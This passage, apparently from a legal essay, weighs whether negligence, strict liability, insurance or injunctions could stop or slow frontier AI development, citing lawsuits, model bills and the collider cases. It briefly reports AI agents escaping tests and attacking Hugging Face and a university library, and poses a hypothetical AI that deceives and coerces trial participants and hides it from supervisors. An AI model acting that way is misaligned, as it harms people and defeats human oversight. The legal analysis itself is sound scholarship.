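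### When no precaution is enough

Residual risk is what remains after a developer has taken every reasonable precaution. A hypothetical example from Ramakrishnan's article helps show why it is a problem for negligence. A model could cause $200 billion of damage, and the chance of this is 1% with basic safeguards, 0.5% with better ones, and 0.1% with a comprehensive programme costing $200 million. Going from 0.5% to 0.1% cuts the expected loss by $800 million, so a developer that refused to pay for the comprehensive programme would be careless. A developer that did pay would still impose an expected loss of $200 million on other people, with no further safeguard to buy. It could remove that loss only by keeping the model off the market or never building it.

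Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a court applying negligence law would examine a developer's testing and safeguards, but probably not its decision to train and deploy a system that nobody fully understands. Similarly, if a driver runs someone over in an SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. A company that had done all the standard checks would therefore be unlikely to be liable for a massive internet scam run on its model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards probably wouldn't hold.

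In a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil applied this to failures that come from behaviour "current science cannot predict or prevent". He wrote that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" in those cases, because a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out. Weil thinks the responsible course may be to hold a model back until the science improves. He thinks negligence gives the company too little reason to do so, and wants strict liability instead.

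This reflects a distinction economists draw between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk for very little benefit, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing that route.

Ramakrishnan replies that Weil has misdescribed the law. Releasing a model despite a large residual risk could count as doing too much of an activity, but it is at least as natural to call it a careless way of developing AI. More importantly, he argues, courts can find a defendant negligent for carrying on an activity that nobody can do without unreasonably endangering others. He relies partly on two cases, one about cricket and one about a diet pill.

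In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a batsman had hit a ball out of a cricket ground and injured a woman in the road outside. Lord Reid, a judge in the House of Lords, said that if playing cricket on a ground unavoidably put outsiders in substantial danger, it "should not be played there at all". This is almost exactly the principle that advocates of a pause need. It goes further than the Hand formula, because Reid said he would not consider how difficult the danger was to remedy. On his approach, a developer whose model posed a substantial risk could not defend itself by proving that waiting would cost $10 billion.

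But the cricket club won, because players had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in thirty years and the judges thought the risk small enough to ignore. Reid's remark was not needed for the decision, and an American court could disregard it anyway. He was also talking about one particular ground. The club could have played somewhere else, but a developer whose AI system might escape onto the internet cannot remove that risk by building it somewhere remote.

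The American case *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) is more direct. A woman had died after taking the diet drug Redux, and the manufacturer argued that the law allowed claims only for faulty production or inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania disagreed. It described a drug company's duty as a continuum, from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to withdrawing the drug or never selling it. This implies that for some products the only reasonable precaution is to keep them off the market.

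The threshold in *Lance* is high, because the court was describing a drug "too harmful to be used by anyone". A claimant would have to persuade a court to extend the principle to frontier models, which benefit most of their users while endangering everybody. That extension seems reasonable, since bystanders have not accepted the risk in return for the benefit, but *Lance* doesn't establish it.

Ramakrishnan also cites an authority that partly helps the other side, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by judges, lawyers and scholars. A comment to section 7, on duty, concerns the claim that it is negligent "merely to engage in the activity of manufacturing a product". Under that comment, a court may consider competing social concerns and the groups affected, and may decide that the manufacturer owed no duty at all. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes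 dismiss cases this way, but he doubts they would do so for AI, because society tolerates the ordinary risks of driving but has no similar custom of tolerating the release of systems that might do serious and unpredictable harm.

His examples are a model that encourages a child to kill himself and one that steals property, and he is convincing on both. It is hard to imagine a judge telling the child's parents that they have no claim because the company could not have prevented the harm. He says he found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defence, and that each had claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. A company that admitted it couldn't control its model and released it anyway would risk punitive damages.

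A claim that an entire industry should have stopped building is different because it would ask one jury to weigh medical progress, national security and human survival. Under the Restatement comment, a judge may consider exactly these kinds of competing concerns before a jury is involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability when it would be "enormous" or "indeterminate". Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument on the principle, because nothing in negligence law makes the decision to build immune from review. But Weil may be the better guide to what a court would do if asked to condemn frontier development as a whole.

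Negligence law can apply to a company's internal work before any release. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers prompting a model to write a computer worm, which then escaped the test environment and damaged machines around the world. They thought the developer might well be liable. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face two years later came close to this scenario. A victim who suffered losses in such an incident could base a claim on ordinary failures of containment and monitoring, without having to prove that OpenAI should never have built the agents.

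### What the chatbot suits have tested

AI negligence lawsuits have mostly concerned chatbots and individual deaths. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother alleged that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into an intense emotional relationship that contributed to his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims, including negligence, to proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will probably never produce a verdict on what reasonable care requires.

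*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, concerns Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. The family's lawyers claim that Sam Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day, cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and had taken reasonable steps before and after release.

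Many similar claims have followed. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court, most of them alleging strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If so, product liability law would not apply to it, but the negligence claims would remain. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. State attorneys general are also suing, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight new suits from them and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October.

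These cases show that families can sue AI developers for negligence and get at least some claims past a motion to dismiss. They are a much weaker guide to how courts would handle a catastrophe, because the victims were users, their conversations left a written record, and the precautions in dispute were familiar, such as ending a dangerous conversation or alerting someone who could help. A family can win without any court considering whether OpenAI should have built the model.

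The most relevant part of *Raine* is the allegation that OpenAI launched before its safety team had finished testing. If a jury found that OpenAI should have waited, it would be accepting that launching too soon can be a breach of the duty of care. But the team had tests to run and could estimate how long they would take. Advocates of a pause want developers to wait for methods that nobody has invented yet, and nobody can say when they will be ready.

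A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises a different question: whether a developer owes a duty to people harmed by a user of its chatbot. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. A ruling on how far a developer's duty extends beyond its users would matter for any larger disaster, since nearly all the victims would be non-users.

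One recent suit does concern catastrophe. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a California court for an injunction, rather than damages, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They rely on a statute about unlawful and unfair business practices. The complaint is more useful here for its collection of the companies' own statements about the danger.

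### Whether going ahead is reckless

People who call frontier development reckless are usually making a moral claim, which can be true even where a legal claim would fail. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people he endangered, though none of them can sue him. Similarly, it could be wrong to train a model that had a serious chance of killing people, even if it turned out to be harmless.

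The moral claim depends more on what the developer believed. Recklessness means knowing about a substantial risk and taking it without adequate justification, so it would be odd to call a developer reckless if he sincerely put the danger at one in a million. He might still be negligent, because a careful developer would have known better.

The companies' leaders know about the risk. Weil notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The lawyers for the Irreplaceable Education Fund quote Dario Amodei as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. That includes outcomes well short of extinction, but a one-in-four chance of any of them is substantial. The lawyers also cite a document from Anthropic's share offering, in which the company warned that the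 entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

It is much harder to say whether the risk is justified. A surgeon may rightly perform an operation that has a 25% chance of killing the patient if the patient agrees and would probably die without it. AI developers can point to people whose lives their technology might save, but not everyone they are putting at risk is dying, and not everyone has agreed. A legislature could give a kind of consent on the public's behalf, which is a good reason to put the decision before one.

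A judge can't rule on this moral conclusion alone, because a court needs an injured claimant and proof of causation. Board members should probably still consider it, even after the company's lawyers have said that nobody is likely to win a suit.

### "Others would build it anyway"

Developers often reply that stopping would achieve nothing because somebody else would build the same system. In court, this would first come up as an argument about causation. If a rival's model would have caused the same catastrophe anyway, the defendant's conduct doesn't seem to have made the difference.

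Courts are wary of the argument that someone else would have caused the same harm anyway. When two carelessly started fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts generally hold each person who started one responsible. A developer who points to a rival's model has a weaker excuse than those defendants, because the rival's model never harmed anyone. The argument can sometimes reduce what a defendant owes. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy fell from a bridge, grabbed a power company's wire and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire court said that the company would owe nothing for his death if the fall would probably have killed him anyway. But the boy was already falling, and a developer would need to show that the harm from a competitor was comparably imminent. Believing that a competitor would have built a similar model in a year or two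 falls well short of that.

The reply is stronger on the question of breach. In the earlier example, a six-month delay costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of harm by two percentage points. If rivals would create four-fifths of the same danger anyway, a delay by one company lowers that chance by only 0.4 points. The delay is then worth $4 billion, less than it costs, so the company may go ahead under the negligence standard.

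However, a company that assumes rivals would replace its models when it counts the harm must assume the same when it counts the benefits, and this reduces the burden. If rivals would supply nearly identical models, the public loses very little when one company waits, and much of that company's $10 billion is business that would go to its competitors. If the net loss to everyone is only $2 billion, waiting is required after all, though courts have not settled whether they would offset the competitors' gains in this way.

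The standard example in ethics is Bernard Williams's 1973 story of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and he learns that if he refuses, it will go to someone who would pursue the work more enthusiastically. If only results mattered, George should accept. Williams used the story to argue that results can't be all that matters, because George is also responsible for what he himself does with his life.

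Even judged only by results, the developers' version of this argument holds only if a rival will build the same thing at about the same time and be no more careful. The first condition is doubtful almost by definition for the company in the lead. Its releases also show competitors what is possible and give them a reason to hurry, so it may be creating some of the rivalry it uses as an excuse.

The reply that others would build anyway also justifies building only until those others agree to stop. Amodei accepts this, at least in principle, since he has said that Anthropic should join a verifiable global pause that included China. Mark Zuckerberg has objected even to a coordinated slowdown, so he needs another justification for building.

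## Judging whether strict liability could do the work of a pause

Under negligence law, a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution owes nothing for harm its model still causes. Strict liability would make the developer pay however careful it had been. Some supporters offer it as an alternative to a ban, because a company that expected to pay for every accident might choose to wait until it could build its next model more safely. This incentive depends on the company being able to pay for the harm.

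### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that stay hazardous however carefully people do them. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is "abnormally dangerous" if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies, and a jury usually sets the damages.

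Weil compares frontier developers to a blaster whose rubble hits a passer-by, or a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. Both must pay for the harm even if they were careful. The comparison fits the first part of the test fairly well, because nobody has a reliable way to align systems more capable than their makers, so reasonable care leaves much of the danger in place. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI exposes computer networks to a risk that no safeguard fully removes. But Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for injuries and property damage, not stolen data or lost money. A model that disabled a hospital's equipment could meet that requirement, but the Hugging Face attack probably wouldn't.

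The second part of the test is harder to meet. Ramakrishnan expects common usage to become a serious obstacle as more developers, in more countries, build models with dangerous capabilities. The Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as common usage even where a single company does it, because the wires reach nearly every home. This weakens the argument that training frontier models is uncommon because only a handful of companies do it, even though a great many people use AI.

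Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what buyers do with them. A gun shop, for example, isn't strictly liable for a shooting. A developer could rely on that rule if a customer used its model to make a weapon, but the rule would help much less if the developer's own agents escaped during testing. Strict liability therefore suits loss of control better than misuse. Even for loss of control, a judge would have to extend the doctrine, whereas a legislature could declare that building frontier models qualifies.

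### The benefits a developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan thinks a legislature shouldn't impose strict liability. Many of AI's benefits go to people who never pay the developer, so strict liability would make a company pay for all the harm its models cause while receiving only some of the benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn its developer $3 billion, benefit other people by $10 billion and cause $5 billion of harm. Society would be $8 billion better off, but a strictly liable developer would lose $2 billion by releasing the model, so it would keep it off the market. Under negligence law, the developer could release the model and owe nothing, provided a court agreed that the release was reasonable.

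He argues that much of the damage would come from small decisions about how a model responds. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, it would train its model to refuse far too many questions about doses. He also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and empty it. Almost no court would make the developer pay for the theft.

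Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should reward such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits and prizes, and still make developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would make the company richer but leave it just as eager to refuse risky questions. Only a subsidy for particular useful answers would change that, and no legislature is likely to design one.

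He has the stronger argument about ordinary harms. The dispute is closer for catastrophes, because a legislature could limit strict liability to exceptionally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leave medical advice and programming lessons to negligence law. Ramakrishnan objects that the line would be hard to draw: a model that can attack a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in software is harder to classify, because defenders need it too. A rule based on the size of the harm would avoid having to classify capabilities, but it would still ignore the benefits to outsiders.

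### Letting developers decide when to wait

The idea that liability can shut down a dangerous activity is old. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to a haystack. The English court said that if the profits from a dangerous machine would not cover the damage it did, the machine was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". An owner who had to pay for that damage would give up the machine without an official ban.

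Weil applies the same reasoning to AI. On the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said that if a company thought deploying a system carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he would want it to "wait six months until better interpretability tools come around". The government wouldn't need to know which precautions worked, since the companies have most of the expertise and would be motivated to use it. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he adds that people wouldn't have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. If it proved fairly safe, developers would pay little, whereas a ban would be costly either way.

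In the earlier example, waiting six months costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm by two percentage points. A company that would have to pay the whole $1 trillion values that reduction at $20 billion, so it waits. No court has to find that going ahead would be careless, so the dispute over whether negligence law applies to the decision to build no longer matters.

However, the company acts on its own estimate of the risk. A chief executive who thought waiting would cut that risk by only half a percentage point would value waiting at $5 billion and continue development. Strict liability would therefore most restrain the developers who were already worried, and the most confident ones might pull ahead, whereas a ban would stop both groups.

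### A company with only $5 billion to lose

The example also assumes that the company has $1 trillion. A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court would award, and the part it can't pay doesn't deter it. That part is large in Ramakrishnan's earlier example of a $200 billion accident, where the developer has only $5 billion in assets.

If each of his safety budgets is the total spent, the expected cost is the budget plus the probability of the accident times the loss. The loss is $200 billion for society but only $5 billion for a strictly liable company.

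| Total safety spending | Chance of accident | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | **$60 million** |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | **$400 million** | $205 million |

Society does best if the company spends $200 million, but the company does best if it spends $10 million. The $200 million programme would become the company's cheapest option only if the company had more than $37.5 billion to lose.

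The same gap affects the decision to wait. After spending $10 million, the company still has a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of $50 million. It would refuse a delay that cost more than $50 million, even if the delay removed the danger completely. Society would gain from that delay as long as it cost less than $2 billion, forty times as much.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives a company in this position a better incentive, because a careful company may owe nothing. On these figures, the advantage is limited. If courts accepted the $50 million programme as reasonable care, the company would adopt it, because its expected cost under the cheapest programme is $60 million. If courts required the $200 million programme, the company would do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy.

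Some frontier developers have far more than $5 billion, and liability for a $200 billion accident might strongly deter them. But a larger disaster could cost more than any company could pay. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Liability can also make matters worse after an accident. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer expecting a ruinous judgment may release something riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive.

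If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to sue, so the company can expect to pay no damages whatever precautions it takes. Its leaders would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they would have that reason without any law. In AXRP's interview, Weil adds that losing your own life is not as bad for you as the loss of eight billion lives is for the world.

### Charging for disasters a company could not afford

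Weil proposes using punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's compensation, to make developers pay for catastrophic risks through lawsuits over smaller accidents. Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

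That award is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the Constitution. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to allow high multiples and that current law requires proof of malice or recklessness. A statute could remove that requirement, but not the constitutional limit on multiples.

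The calculation also works only if every risky deployment leads to a small accident and a successful suit. If one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. Multiplying the award by ten would correct this in theory, but a company with $5 billion couldn't pay $20 billion. Weil accepts that his scheme deters little if developers expect few small accidents that lead to successful suits. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' estimates would vary so much that a developer might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

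Compulsory insurance would come closer to a pause. Under Weil's version, the required cover would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer could deploy the model only if it found a policy it could afford or raised enough capital to cover itself. Suppose an insurer covered the whole $200 billion in Ramakrishnan's example and priced the risk correctly. It would have to charge at least $2 billion if the company spent $10 million on safety, but only $200 million if the company spent $200 million, so the company would choose the larger safety programme, which is also the best one for society.

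But Weil said in 2024 that insurance policies tended to cover at most about $10 billion. Cover of that size would lead the company to spend $50 million on safety, still short of $200 million. Insurers may also be unable to price the risk. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the trouble they had pricing the risk of cyberattacks. Victims kept most incidents quiet, so insurers had little data, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led them to double or triple many customers' premiums. Insurers judged customers' security by questionnaire and based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company with better defences often paid no less.

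Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends a narrower mandate that covers only catastrophes. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the few developers it covered, could afford to inspect its clients closely because no competitor could undercut it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it didn't fund the research. Even a specialist would have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, so it might refuse to write policies because it couldn't price them. If a legislature required more cover than anyone sold, it would impose a pause without having debated whether to do so.

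Trout's earlier proposal makes the government the insurer. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a computing threshold, and the fee would depend on experts' estimates of the danger. To encourage honesty, the surveyed experts would earn more for answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. Most of the experts would be independent, and officials could leave out a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. Part of the money would go to safety research. Because the developer pays before training, it can't avoid paying by going bankrupt later, and the fee could in principle reflect even the risk of extinction.

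That fee would be hard to set. If extinction counts as a loss of $80,000 trillion, as in the earlier calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of it would mean a fee of $80 billion, and a 1% chance would mean a fee of $800 trillion, which would amount to a ban. Honest experts could easily disagree about the probability by enough to turn a fee a rich company could pay into one nobody could. Trout also notes that governments are themselves judgment-proof against existential risks, so the fee could deter developers but could never compensate anyone for extinction.

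Friedman would make the other frontier companies pay whatever the responsible company couldn't. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. Victims would recover more, and companies would have a reason to watch their rivals and share safety tools. But the company in Ramakrishnan's example would still have only $5 billion to lose, so its incentives wouldn't change unless its rivals could put pressure on it. To do that, they would need to see one another's secrets, and an agreement among them to slow down might break competition law. A formula based on size would also charge a large, careful company more than a small, careless one.

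### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter published a strict liability bill for US states to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to decide whether AI is in common usage. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

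- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

The deaths and injuries could come from one event or accumulate over twelve months. The bill covers developers that have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations), though companies have trained some frontier models with less. This figure is in brackets, and each state could change it. The model must also be general-purpose and capable of causing harm on this scale.

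Victims could collect the full amount from any frontier developer that had contributed to the model, and that developer could then seek a share from the others. A company that published a model's weights, the settings that let anyone run it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Ordinary users, universities and unaffiliated businesses that build on the model would be exempt from liability under the Act. No developer could argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives another reason for the bill, which is that victims can't easily prove negligence when the company controls the evidence.

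The bill leaves smaller harms under existing law, so it would spare many of the useful services that Ramakrishnan says strict liability would suppress. It does little about judgment-proof companies because it has no insurance requirement and no punitive damages for near misses. The company in his example would still spend $10 million on safety. The state's attorney general could seek an injunction, but because the bill requires companies to pay for harm and doesn't prohibit building, a judge might well refuse to use it to stop a training run. Several provisions also refer to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never properly defines.

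Weil helped design a narrower bill in Rhode Island, Senate Bill 358, which would cover misaligned behaviour that fell far short of a catastrophe. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it begins stealing people's identities. The original developer would be liable if the victims could show that a person who did this would be committing a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model had intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

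OpenAI has backed a bill that would do nearly the reverse of strict liability. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers from some suits over disasters of similar size if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A company that met those conditions would have less reason to wait than under ordinary negligence law.

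### The incentive not to look

A company that tests its model for dangers creates evidence that a victim's lawyers can use. The results may help prove that the model caused the injury, and may show that the company knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan points out that makers of toxic chemicals have long faced the same temptation not to investigate. This temptation matters more with AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

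Under strict liability, victims would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove that its model caused their injury. Evidence of causation would also cost the developer more than it does under negligence law. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its records may show who used it for a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Under either rule, the developer may therefore prefer to publish the weights, even though this is more dangerous, but under negligence law a court could at least hold that choice against it.

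Liability can persuade a developer to wait only if the developer thinks the danger is serious, but it also gives the developer a reason not to find out whether it is. Ramakrishnan suggests legislatures could impose extra damages on companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm, or make directors personally liable if they haven't employed independent evaluators, but he doubts this would be enough.

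### Audits, licences and a halt

He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and must give officials or independent experts the power to check their work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature, but he now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging while the understanding of AI safety remains "nascent".

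This supports audits and licensing more directly than a pause. Auditors could find risks that a company had avoided looking for, but they couldn't stop anything without the power to refuse permission. A licensing authority would have that power, and in Ramakrishnan's example it could require the $200 million programme. The remaining expected loss would then be $200 million, so stopping altogether would be worthwhile only if it cost society less than that.

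But the example assumes that a programme can cut the risk to 0.1% and that somebody can verify this. Nobody can yet do either for systems more capable than their makers. If developers had to prove that their models were safe, a licensing authority would have to reject them all, and licensing would become a pause. The authority would probably have to approve most models if it had to prove that they were dangerous.

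Weil wrote in 2024 that no set of rules could ensure the safety of frontier AI, "short of enforcing a global ban" on models beyond some level of capability. He was arguing for liability over regulation. But liability is weakest for the disasters that a ban is meant to prevent, so his remark also supports a pause. That support isn't conclusive, because a legislature might reasonably accept a licensing system that reduced the risk without eliminating it.

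## Finding a legal power to stop development before harm occurs

Courts award damages only after an injury, so neither negligence law nor strict liability can directly stop a training run. A pause needs a legal order before any injury occurs. A judge could issue an injunction, which a company must obey or be punished for contempt. A legislature could ban the work or let an official refuse permission for it. In the autumn of 2026, American campaigners pursued both a bill in Congress and a lawsuit in San Francisco.

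### Forbidding something that may never happen

Judges often forbid conduct before it hurts anyone. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) gives the examples of restraining orders against violent partners and orders that protect trade secrets. Outside such settled categories, American courts rarely stop an activity just because it is unreasonably risky. Johnson, a law professor, gives two main reasons. The first is that the judge would have to predict facts, and judges are much better at settling law. The second is that the question seldom reaches a judge, because police and regulators usually deal with dangerous conduct first. The second reason has little force for AI development, since no American regulator has a clear power to stop a training run.

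Advocates of a pause could cite *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A mining company in eastern Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside, and a railway feared landslides onto its track. The trial judge refused to intervene because a slide would kill people only if it coincided with a train. The appeal court agreed that a disaster was unlikely but reversed him, holding that "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

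Taken literally, that sentence would have stopped the trains as well. The facts were also easier to establish than they would be for AI, because everyone understood how landslides happen and the trial judge himself thought some slipping probable. But in an older case, *Brennan v. Gellick* (1892), the court refused to forbid blasting in New York that had already damaged a neighbour's property, since calling blasting unlawful would "put an end to all public improvements". AI developers would make much the same argument about medical research.

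Nuisance law offers another route, because a judge can sometimes forbid an "anticipatory" nuisance before it begins. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everybody shares, such as clean water. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois closed a chemical waste dump and made its owner dig up the waste before the chemicals had poisoned anyone. The majority relied on evidence that substantial injury was highly probable. One judge wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe, and a claim about AI catastrophe would need that version of the rule.

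A public nuisance suit to stop AI development would need the right claimant. A public official can sue over a public nuisance, but a private person generally has to show an injury different in kind from everyone else's, and extinction would injure everyone in the same way.

Federal courts also require standing, which means the claimant must face a concrete injury that the defendant is causing and that a court order would relieve. A future injury must be imminent, or there must be a substantial risk of it. To get a preliminary injunction, which stops the activity until trial, the claimant must then show that irreparable harm is likely. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court held that a possibility of such harm is not enough. Someone who puts the chance of a permanent AI catastrophe between 1% and 20% would struggle to show that it is likely, even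 if they consider the risk intolerable.

A claimant could point to smaller harms that are likely. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs in San Francisco list several incidents from 2026, including an attempt by AI agents to hack a university's digital library and a false report that a model sent to the Philadelphia police. More incidents of this kind seem very probable. But judges usually fit the order to the harm. If agents keep escaping from tests, a court can order the company to disconnect its test machines from the internet without ordering it to stop development. Nobody can prove that a harm serious enough to justify a pause is likely.

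Judges are also reluctant to decide technical policy. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked the courts to limit power companies' carbon emissions as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court refused, mainly because Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency the job of regulating emissions, but it added that judges lack an agency's scientific resources. Only the point about resources applies to AI, because Congress has given nobody the job of limiting it.

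### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

Courts have already faced a claim that a research project might destroy the world. In March 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, months before it was due to start. The collider, which belongs to the European intergovernmental laboratory CERN, smashes subatomic particles together in a 27-kilometre ring beneath the French-Swiss border. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* identifies the men as Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer. They feared that the collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or set off one of two runaway reactions involving exotic particles.

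CERN was hard to reach through the courts, so the plaintiffs relied on an American statute, the National Environmental Policy Act. They argued that the US agencies helping to pay for the collider first had to prepare an environmental impact statement, but the Act applies only to "major Federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, less than 10%, and had only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. She held that this involvement was not a major federal action and dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. She also rejected a claim based on a European statement of the precautionary principle, because that statement had never become part of US law.

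Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in the political process. Johnson points out that even if the plaintiffs had won, the Act would have required a halt only until the agencies had written their statement.

Wagner appealed and lost on a different ground. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges held that he had no standing, because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. They added that nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so an order against the US government would have left the collider running.

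European courts were no more receptive. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because CERN has immunity by treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights refused to intervene in a short email that gave no reasons. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected another claimant's case in 2010. It held that a claimant must show some conceivable link between the experiment and the alleged harm, even if that harm is the destruction of the Earth.

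The collider has now run for years without destroying anything. The American judges never formed a view of the risk, so this record doesn't show that they judged it correctly.

### How a judge could weigh the end of the world

Johnson thinks courts should decide such cases on their merits, but he first explains why the usual methods fail. When a judge balances the hardships, the loss of the planet outweighs any delay to physics research. Judges also screen expert witnesses, partly by asking whether their theory can be tested and whether other scientists accept it. Here the decisive test might destroy the planet, and acceptance by physicists proves little when the complaint is that physicists have misjudged their own experiment.

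Comparing costs with benefits, as the Hand formula does for negligence, works no better. Richard Posner, a federal judge, had applied this method to an earlier collider on Long Island and found the experiment was not worth running. Johnson repeated the calculation with two of Posner's guesses changed, raising the yearly research benefit from $250 million to $350 million and lowering the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000.

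| Over ten years, after discounting | Posner | Johnson's variation |
|---|---|---|
| Research benefit | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of building and running | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Value of everything lost in an extinction | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Chance of extinction | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
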